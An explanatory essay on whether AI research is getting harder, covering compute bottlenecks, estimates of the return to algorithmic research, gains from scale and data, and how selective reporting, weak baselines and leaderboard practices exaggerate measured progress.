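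Unlike manufacturing workers, AI systems that do research could also become smarter and faster, as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Smarter researchers might learn more from experiments that use the same computing power, by designing them better in ways that extra people of ordinary ability might never find. But the survey estimate is a guess by eight people, and it covers only differences in ability among humans.

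Davidson's most technical argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. But the lab will also use the better algorithms in its final training runs, which raises the capability of frontier models. If useful experiments must be close to the frontier, they must reach that higher capability too, which cancels the efficiency gain, and the lab can run no more of them than before.

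Davidson replies that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments. He says the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. He argues that if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

But the number of researchers grew over the same period. If it rose tenfold while the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same, research effort would still have grown about 2.4-fold, given a σ of 0.71 and equal weights. Progress can therefore continue for some time despite a serious bottleneck. Some of the measured progress may also have come from larger training runs, since certain methods save more compute at larger scales. The past decade is good evidence against a σ of zero, but not against a σ of 0.7.

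He also argues that AI can be improved in several ways, and only one of them has to work without much computing power. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, write better software around existing models, or improve the training data. This is plausible for the early gains. But there is a limit to how efficient existing code can become, and a lab that has used up the improvements that need little computing power will be left with those that need large experiments.

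Much of Davidson's case depends on a judgement about the maximum possible speed of progress. He thinks it implausible that the limit is below ten times today's pace, because unlimited brilliant researchers could improve every part of the process at once. The five researchers Forethought interviewed expected 900 times as much labour to speed up progress by 2 to 20 times. With equal weights, this corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 0.93, which overlaps with Davidson's range but extends well below it. σ could be higher if crowding is part of the reason the expected speed-up is so much smaller than the increase in labour.

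The limit on progress depends as much on the assumption of equal weights as on σ. If spending shares are a guide, computing power has a weight of at least 0.66 at Anthropic. With that weight, a σ of 0.83 limits progress to about 8 times its current speed instead of 32, and a σ of 0.71 limits it to less than 3 times.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40% despite the limits on computing power. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. That position would be easier to defend with the weights that Anthropic's spending implies than with his equal weights.

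## Whether AI research is getting harder

A lab with plenty of researchers and chips will still slow down if each improvement takes more work than the last. Economists have seen this happen in many other fields. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. By 2020, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to Bloom and colleagues.

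Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of chip researchers by dividing spending on chip research by researchers' wages, which gives the number of people the budget could have hired. Chips improved by about 35% a year throughout as this number grew, so each researcher contributed less and less. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on an early version of the paper, said research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years.

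Farming shows much the same pattern. Research on corn and soybeans grew at least sixfold, but their yields rose no faster. However, cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods while research effort stayed roughly constant, and before 1990 some areas of medicine got steady or even rising benefits from the same amount of research.

The evidence for the economy as a whole is weaker. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' American data for 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 66 yearly observations provided only about as much information as three for distinguishing crowding from rising difficulty. The data were even consistent with the number of researchers having no effect. So ideas may have become harder to find, or the researchers counted may not have been the ones who mattered.

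Researchers may also have been pursuing other goals. Chip designers care about more than transistor density, and some crop scientists work on drought resistance. But Clancy calculates that this could explain the whole decline only if the share of chip research devoted to density had fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015, which he finds implausible.

### Whether steady gains should count as a decline

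Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, but Clancy objects that a falling growth rate doesn't necessarily mean research is getting harder. Clancy uses an example like that of a cook who invents one new recipe every year. The cookbook grows by 10% a year when it has 10 recipes, but by only 1% when it has 100. Bloom and colleagues would therefore count the cook as less productive, even though inventing a recipe is no harder than before.

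He replies that economists' models already allow for this. Researchers use computers, instruments and published knowledge, all of which improve as the economy grows. The same number of people should therefore make larger and larger absolute gains, enough to keep the percentage gain steady. The data contradict that prediction. Clancy adds that people care about the percentage gain anyway, because they expect computers to double in speed every few years.

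A stronger reason to use percentages in AI is that a model's capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so raising algorithmic efficiency from 100 to 300 improves a model as much as raising it from 1 to 3. A team that started at 1 and added two units of efficiency every year would improve its models a lot in the first year and very little once efficiency reached 100. Its users would see progress slow, even if the team found each addition equally easy.

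### Early evidence from benchmarks and papers

In a 2020 master's thesis that Clancy describes, Besiroglu looked for the same decline in machine learning. He compared the number of people publishing papers in each area with progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures of computer vision. The number of computer-vision researchers rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress, so progress per researcher fell. He found the same for language processing and for machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

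These results predate ChatGPT and most of the spending on large language models. They may also partly reflect how benchmarks work. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that on many widely used tests, such as the programming test HumanEval, the best systems quickly reached almost identical scores. Halving a model's errors raises its score by 25 points if it starts at 50%, but by only 5 points if it starts at 90%. Scores can therefore rise more slowly even when research is no harder.

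Counting authors also leaves out computing power. If each researcher had more of it every year, total research effort grew faster than the number of authors, and research productivity fell even more than Besiroglu estimated.

Another sign of rising difficulty would be a growing "burden of knowledge", meaning that researchers have to learn more before they can discover anything new. This would probably lead them to specialise, form larger teams and cite more earlier work. One analyst counted authors and references in 5,186 papers from long-established AI journals and conferences and in 1,422 prominent preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). Team sizes and reference lists both grew between 1983 and 2023, fastest among the preprints.

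A critic of this analysis replied that publishing habits could explain both trends. Students who have to produce more papers can join each other's projects, and editors may expect longer reference lists. Unlike researchers doing similar studies of mathematics and economics, the analyst also didn't look separately at first-time authors, so the change could partly reflect a greater number of established academics with many collaborators. AI teams may also have grown because large experiments need more engineers. Team sizes and reference lists are therefore weak evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

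### The return to research

A more direct approach is to estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, where each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, which is the value Cunningham and colleagues use. If efficiency rises tenfold each year while effort triples, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

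Epoch AI describes the return in terms of all the research ever done. Doubling that total doubles efficiency if the return is 1 and quadruples it if the return is 2.

Research can get harder and still have a high return. Spending on chip research grew by about 6.8% a year after allowing for wages, while chips improved by about 35% a year, or about five times as fast, which is a return of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies a return of only about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but a given increase in research effort produced far more improvement in chips than in the whole economy.

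For AI, the answer depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is right. Epoch's review, by Anson Ho, includes his own best guess, a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and 2025 estimates by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table's last column shows the return each implies if research effort triples every year.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Range | Implied return |
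|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 1.0 (0.4 to 3.8) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.1 (0.6 to 3.6) |
| Scher's best guess | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.8) |

Ho warns that the data behind such estimates are poor. Analysts often don't know how much compute a developer used, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. In 2024, he and his co-authors assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, an assumption he now calls clearly false. Whitfill has argued that it could have made their estimate of efficiency growth up to nine times too high.

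Growth in research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. They assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, but staff numbers include people who do no research. If researchers account for a third of spending and their number grows by only 50% a year, while compute grows 3.3-fold, total effort grows about 2.5-fold a year. An efficiency gain of 3× a year would then imply a return of 1.2 instead of 1.

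AI systems that help with research have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this use of AI because they don't know how much labs spend on it. If it was already a large part of research effort, total effort grew faster than they assume and the return on that effort is lower.

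### Estimates from other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return in five areas of software, several of them outside AI. Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. SAT solvers check whether logical conditions can all be true at once. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and a more efficient system needs fewer attempts.

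| Area | Middle estimate of the return | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

For every area except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for total improvement over several years, so their starting assumptions strongly influenced the results. They measured effort by counting papers' authors. If labs' computing power grew faster than the number of authors, the true returns are lower than their estimates. The range for chess is approximate because they gave a standard error of 0.15 instead of a range.

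The chess data are much better. Stockfish is a chess program whose developers test possible improvements on volunteers' computers. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency, and they used the number of tests run each day to measure effort. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, but their full statistical model gives 0.83.

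The two figures differ so much because simple division works only if growth is steady. If 0.83 is right, effort growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and Stockfish had been improving much faster than that. AI could also be improving faster than it can sustain. The returns of 1 to 2.7 in the earlier table also come from simple division, and some of the recent pace may come from easy improvements that labs are using up.

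Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also examined the return to AI software research in a 2025 report for Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues cite this report and work by Erdil and colleagues as evidence that efficiency growth would not accelerate if research effort stayed constant, which means that β in the equation for new ideas is not below zero. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1, the level that determines whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement. Eth and Davidson pointed out that these estimates assume efficiency grows only 3× a year, which Epoch considers too low.

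### What would happen if research effort stopped growing

Imagine that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, and that λ and β are both 1. Labs then stop hiring and stop adding computing power for research. With these exponents, the equation for new ideas becomes

dA/dt = R

so constant effort adds the same amount of efficiency every year. If efficiency is 1 when the freeze begins, it is rising at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. After three years it reaches 1 + 3 × 1.1, or 4.3. Without the freeze it would have reached 27.

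Efficiency still more than doubles in the first year of the freeze but rises by only about a third in the third year. Labs might therefore take some time to notice how much they depended on growth in research effort.

The result depends on the individual values of λ and β as well as their ratio. If both are 0.5, the return is still 1, but efficiency reaches 7.0 after three years instead of 4.3. With a heavier parallelization penalty, each year's extra effort had been contributing less, so labs lose less when effort stops growing. If efficiency had been rising tenfold a year, with λ at 1 and a return of 2.1, it would reach about 21 after three years of frozen effort, instead of the 1,000 it would have reached at the earlier pace.

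A shortage of researchers would be more like a freeze on hiring while computing power kept growing. Suppose computing power keeps tripling every year and accounts for two-thirds of research effort, with researchers accounting for the rest. In the long run, effort grows by a factor of 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, each year. With a return of 1, growth in efficiency eventually slows to the same rate.

Growth slows gradually. With λ and β at 1, efficiency after three years is 13 times its starting level, about half the 27 times it would otherwise have reached. A permanent hiring freeze would therefore slow progress substantially, but much less than freezing computing power as well. If researchers' share is only a fifth, efficiency grows about 2.4× a year in the long run.

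This calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 1, so computing power can always make up for some of the missing researchers. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort cannot rise above a fixed limit however many chips the lab buys, and efficiency growth keeps falling. If it is well above 1, computing power gradually replaces researchers and growth returns towards its old rate. A short hiring freeze would have much the same effect in all three cases.

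### Gains that come from scale

These calculations all attribute efficiency growth to research, but labs may have got much of it by buying more computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

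The researchers began with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as how it represents word order. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. But when the researchers made all the changes at once, efficiency improved by a factor of only 7.9, because some of the improvements overlapped. Even after they added published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the total was only a factor of about 76.

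They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes to see how quickly the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The following gains come from extending that trend to a training run of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but smaller than the runs for the leading models.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
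| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7× |
| All other improvements included | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural one for gains that multiply.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 operations. Moore's law alone would have improved chips 32-fold in ten years. The world's research effort was the same whatever the size of the model, so the return to research on such small models was only about 37% of the return at the 2023 scale (ln 20 / ln 3,360).

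The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose a lab trains a larger model each year with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the lab's efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of a standard Transformer of the same scale.

The largest model in the study's scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the study extrapolates to a 2023 scale more than 100,000 times that of its largest LSTM runs. It also stops at 2023, so it omits reasoning models, and it leaves unexplained a 6.5-fold gap between its total and the 22,000-fold estimate.

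Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the results. Labs expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that get more from small models, as many academic groups already do. If this explanation is right, past progress depended on scale partly because researchers chose to focus on it, and that progress is weaker evidence of what they could discover without scale.

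### Gains that come from data

Better data may explain much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho doubts that changes in design could account for so large a gain.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now remove poor text, adjust the mix of subjects and have other models write examples of the tasks they want a new model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Ho. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

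Training a model on a stronger model's output can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed only 3% as much training compute. Measured this way, efficiency rose more than thirtyfold. But the figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made. Imitation alone can't produce a model much better than the best existing one, so it explains progress among smaller models better than progress at the frontier.

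Direct comparisons of datasets show smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which one new dataset made training ten times as efficient, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. They say newer datasets could matter more, citing Patel and Han's September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Ho isn't fully convinced that data explains everything, because some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very fast progress.

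If Millidge is right, the usual measures of research effort leave out some of the most important work, including work by contractors who write examples and companies that build practice tasks. Spending on them has probably grown very quickly. Counting it would lower the estimated return to research effort, because the same progress would have taken more work.

Some improvements in data can also be made only once. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering the worst pages out of web text is probably one of these, while data for later stages of training may be easier to keep expanding. Labs are only beginning to learn how to build good practice tasks for models, so this part of the research may not have become much harder yet.

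### Steady progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it measures what models can do, whatever the source of the improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

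Research effort kept growing during this time. If it tripled every year, labs were using nine times as much after two years to make about the same yearly gain. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity would then have fallen by two-thirds a year, compared with 6.8% for chips. Much of the difference comes from how quickly AI labs expanded, because a field that triples its effort every year uses up its easy ideas much sooner than one that grows by 7% a year.

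A steady trend in the index doesn't measure how much of the gain came from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling effective compute adds about 7 points, so a rise of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow about 8.6-fold. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. If that pace continued, efficiency had to grow only about 1.9-fold a year to account for the rest. That implies a return of about 0.6 if research effort tripled.

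But Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, better methods and data provided nearly all of the 8.6-fold growth, and the return was close to 2. Developers have published little about training compute since 2024, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

By the same conversion, if a permanent hiring freeze slowed efficiency growth from 3× to 2.1× a year, the capability index would rise about 2.4 points a year more slowly, a reduction of about a sixth from its recent pace. This assumes that labs could still pay for the same growth in training compute, which would become harder if their models improved less and brought in less revenue.

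A single discovery can be worth more than that. Epoch cites an estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient as earlier models on hard science and math questions. A tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index, or roughly a year of progress at the recent rate, although reasoning models also cost more to run. If progress depends on a few discoveries like this, a steady two-year trend is weak evidence about how hard the next one will be.

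### When the easy gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) use what they call an apple-picking model to describe another way research can get harder. Researchers find the easy improvements first, as people pick the lowest apples on a tree. Once those improvements have been found, equally capable researchers find very little by searching further.

For example, if there are 100 improvements to find and a team finds a tenth of the remaining ones each month, it finds 10 in the first month and 9 in the second, but only about one in the 21st, after it has already found 88. Doubling the team then would barely help. In the standard equation, by contrast, a large enough increase in effort can always restore the old rate of progress.

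An analyst who looked only at the first few months of such a project would badly underestimate how hard it would become. Some parts of AI research have obvious limits of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make the model run at most twice as fast.

Other improvements have no such clear limit, and a new approach can make many easy improvements possible. The Transformer gave researchers a new design to refine, and reasoning models gave them new kinds of training to try. Gundlach and colleagues measured small gains from most later changes to the Transformer and a much larger gain from the Transformer itself, and both results fit the apple-picking model well.

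The most direct test so far is a 2026 METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents worked on a contest to make a small language model, NanoGPT, train faster. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress had almost stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns from spending more on people fell much more slowly. People could still find improvements after the agents had run out, so the agents' abilities, not the task, limited their progress. But the agents' progress curve came from a single run, and training one small model faster is a much narrower problem than improving a frontier model.

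## How selective reporting exaggerates measured progress

If published results overstate progress, AI research will look easier than it is. Selective reporting can cause this even when every published number is correct.

The simplest form of selective reporting is leaving failures unpublished. Suppose twenty teams separately test an idea that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a convincing improvement by luck. On average, one team will see an improvement and publish it while the other nineteen move on, so readers see one success and no failures. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) blame both researchers, who fear that admitting failures will make their successes look less impressive, and journals, which prefer positive results.

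A researcher can also run an experiment several times and report only the best result. Training and testing a neural network both involve chance, so the same method gets a different score each time.

Comparing a new method with a weak baseline can also exaggerate progress. A baseline is the existing method that the new one is compared with. If a researcher spends a month adjusting the new method and an afternoon adjusting the old one, the new one may score higher for that reason alone.

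Researchers may also write their hypotheses after seeing the results. Gencoglu and colleagues describe "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Students change a model by trial and error until its score rises, then present an explanation as if they had expected the improvement. Nobody has tested the explanation, because the students fitted it to the only result they had.

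Trial and error is a good way to find improvements, but the results can mislead when researchers use the same test questions to choose their changes and to measure the outcome. Gencoglu and colleagues cite an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, in which several models were 4% to 15% less accurate on a new test set than on the old one. Years of reusing the old test could explain the drop, although the new images may also have been slightly harder.

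### How picking the best run creates a gain

A popular test of mathematical reasoning uses the 30 questions from each year's AIME, an American competition for high-school students, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points to a model's score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran a small DeepSeek model ten times on the 2024 questions. Its scores averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4.8 points.

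Imagine that a team makes a change to this model that has no effect, runs it several times and reports the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, these are the average results:

| Runs of the changed model | Best score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | None |
| 2 | 31.4% | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 36.1% | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 40.7% | 12.0 points |
| 1,000 | 44.3% | 15.6 points |

By reporting the best of ten runs, the team could announce an improvement of about 7 points in a model that is no better than before. The gain would disappear if the team averaged its runs. It would also disappear, on average, if the team reported the best of ten runs for the original model too.

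The same thing can happen without anybody deliberately repeating a run. In ordinary research, a team might try ten versions of a model, each with a slightly different setting, and keep the best one. If the settings don't matter, this is the same as picking the best of ten runs of the same version.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from outside language model research, in work on partial differential equations. Engineers use these equations to describe how air and water move. Computers can take a long time to solve them, and machine learning might give an approximate answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method.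 They found 82. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the comparisons were fair. They required the two methods to be equally accurate or take equally long, because a standard method can run much faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. They also required the standard method to be an efficient one for the equation in question. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. Only 14 clearly followed both, and those tended to report smaller gains.

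McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One machine-learning method went from 1,000 times faster than the standard method to 7 times faster, and another went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simpler equations, so the ten aren't a random sample, but they include some of the field's best-known results.

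They also took a random sample of articles and found 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both, and none gave only negative ones. This alone doesn't prove that researchers were hiding failures, since machine learning might have worked nearly every time.

McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, a technique researchers already knew was slower than standard methods. Only seven of the articles compared the speeds, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 gave the comparison in the abstract. Researchers apparently report speed mainly when it makes their method look good, though some may have left it out because the weakness was already well known.

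The 79% figure probably doesn't apply to frontier models. McGreivy and Hakim attribute some of the weak baselines to machine-learning researchers' limited knowledge of numerical methods and to a shortage of published comparisons between those methods. Language-model researchers are more likely to know the competing methods, and they can test two models on the same questions. A worthless method would also hurt a frontier lab's next training run, while an academic who publishes one may never learn that it doesn't work. But McGreivy and Hakim attribute much of the problem to researchers' freedom to choose what to report and to the rewards for positive results, both of which exist in language-model research too.

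### Faster training that was partly a weak baseline

Re-tests of methods for training language models have found smaller exaggerations. Many claims concern optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Most developers have used AdamW, and many papers claim that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rival optimizers. They tuned each optimizer separately by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly improved the model, and repeating this until nothing helped. They calculated each rival's speed-up by dividing the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given quality by the amount the rival needed, so a speed-up of 2 means the rival needed half as much text.

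| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Re-test, up to about 0.5 billion parameters | Re-test, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| SOAP | 1.4× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2× on average | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant gain | Not tested |

Weak baselines explain much of the difference. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing one of these, the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment), made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed while being no better than a well-tuned AdamW. SOAP's developers had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim came closest to the re-tested result.

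Later studies dispute how quickly the advantage shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers tuned the settings properly for each size. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), AdamW usually needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as SOAP. A re-test can also be unfair if it uses poor settings for the new method.

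The best new optimizers therefore probably speed up training by 1.1 to 1.7 times, rather than 2, at least for small models. None of these experiments used a model close in size to the leading ones. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a twofold speed-up equals about seven and a half months of progress, a 1.4-fold speed-up less than four months, and a 1.1-fold speed-up about one month.

### Gains in reasoning that did not survive

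Many recent papers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to improve models' mathematical reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several of these models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on the smallest tests.

The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10% to 15% over the DeepSeek model on several tests. In the re-test, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME questions, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model. None of the differences was statistically significant. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8%.

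Other gains were real. DeepScaleR, which also used reinforcement learning on the DeepSeek model, raised that model's score from 28.7% to 37.0% on the 2024 questions and from 22.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 ones. Two similar models improved on the 2024 questions but not significantly on the 2025 ones, which suggests that their developers had fitted them too closely to the older test.

Training on worked solutions from a stronger model gave more reliable gains. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on the 2024 questions, up from 12.3% for the model it started from, and 26.0% on the 2025 questions, up from 7.3%. This doesn't show that worked solutions are always better than reinforcement learning, because the DeepSeek model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, so it had less left to gain.

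Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most had understated how good the models were before training. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that a model's score on a mathematics test rose 21.4 points from about 49% after training with random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting score at 64.3%. If their figure is right, the gain was only about 6 points.

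But Chandak and colleagues got the 6 points by comparing published numbers, not by testing both models in the same way. A better test might have raised the trained model's score as well, so their comparison shows that the evidence for the gains is weak, not that the gains are zero. *Mirage or Method?*, a later paper on such surprising results, still says it is unclear when they hold.

Weak baselines can arise by accident, as they did in some research on training reasoning models. The standard method is to train a model on worked solutions first and then use reinforcement learning. Several papers claimed better results from mixing the two. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced much of this advantage to bugs in widely used training software. The software split each batch of examples into pieces, and the main bug made it train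 on only the first piece. This bug affected the worked-solutions baseline but not the mixed methods, which ran on different software.

Fixing the bugs raised the baseline's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. With reinforcement learning added, the standard method averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with a reported 53.2 for the best published mixed method. On a different starting model, Meta's Llama 3.1, the standard method led by 22.2 points. One mixed method still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 compared with 59.9.

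The main bug had been in the software since September 2024. Researchers usually look hard for mistakes when their own method does badly, but have less reason to when the baseline does badly. The papers exaggerated the progress from new methods by understating what the old one could do. Anyone who used the standard method with working software already had a better model than the papers suggested was possible.

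### Choosing which model to submit

Developers can also choose which model to put on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

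Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above its true level.

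They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap is probably real, because voters may have preferred one version. Testing several versions and releasing the best can therefore give users a better model as well as a flattering score. But the site didn't guarantee that the public could use the version on the leaderboard.

Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest larger benefits, but their figures are inconsistent. They say in one place that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty raises it by about 50. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their judgement, and anyone with access to the site could repeat it.

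A company can also raise its score by training on the site's data. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Companies that test more private versions collect more of these conversations.

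### What this means for the pace of progress

Papers that exaggerate their results can mislead observers while the models people use keep improving. A lab can test a published method before spending millions of dollars on it, and drop it if it doesn't work. Developers seem to have been cautious about the new optimizers. According to Wen and colleagues, few large models had been trained with them by 2025, with the notable exception of Kimi K2, which used a version of Muon.

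Selective reporting exaggerates progress most when an estimate combines published claims. Five improvements that were each reported to double training speed would together make training 32 times as fast, but if each actually made it 1.3 times as fast, the combined speedup would be only about 3.7 times. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency avoid this problem because they compare finished models, not claims about methods.

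Developers can inflate the benchmark scores behind those estimates, but this makes progress look faster only if the exaggeration grows over time. Picking the best run can't easily produce that growth. In the AIME example, going from 10 runs to 1,000 raises the apparent gain only from about 7 points to 16. A developer would have to keep multiplying its number of runs for the exaggeration to grow even slowly.

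The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If exaggeration grew by 2 points a year, the true rate would be about 12. For half of the rise over two years to be false, exaggeration would have to grow by about 14 points over those two years, which independent testers should notice.

Fitting models to well-known tests is a bigger worry, because developers can keep adding practice questions that resemble them. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) argues that the apparent gains from reinforcement learning often come from flaws in the benchmarks themselves. New questions are a good check. For example, the 2025 AIME questions provided one for models whose developers had relied on the 2024 questions. Private test sets are also a good check, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

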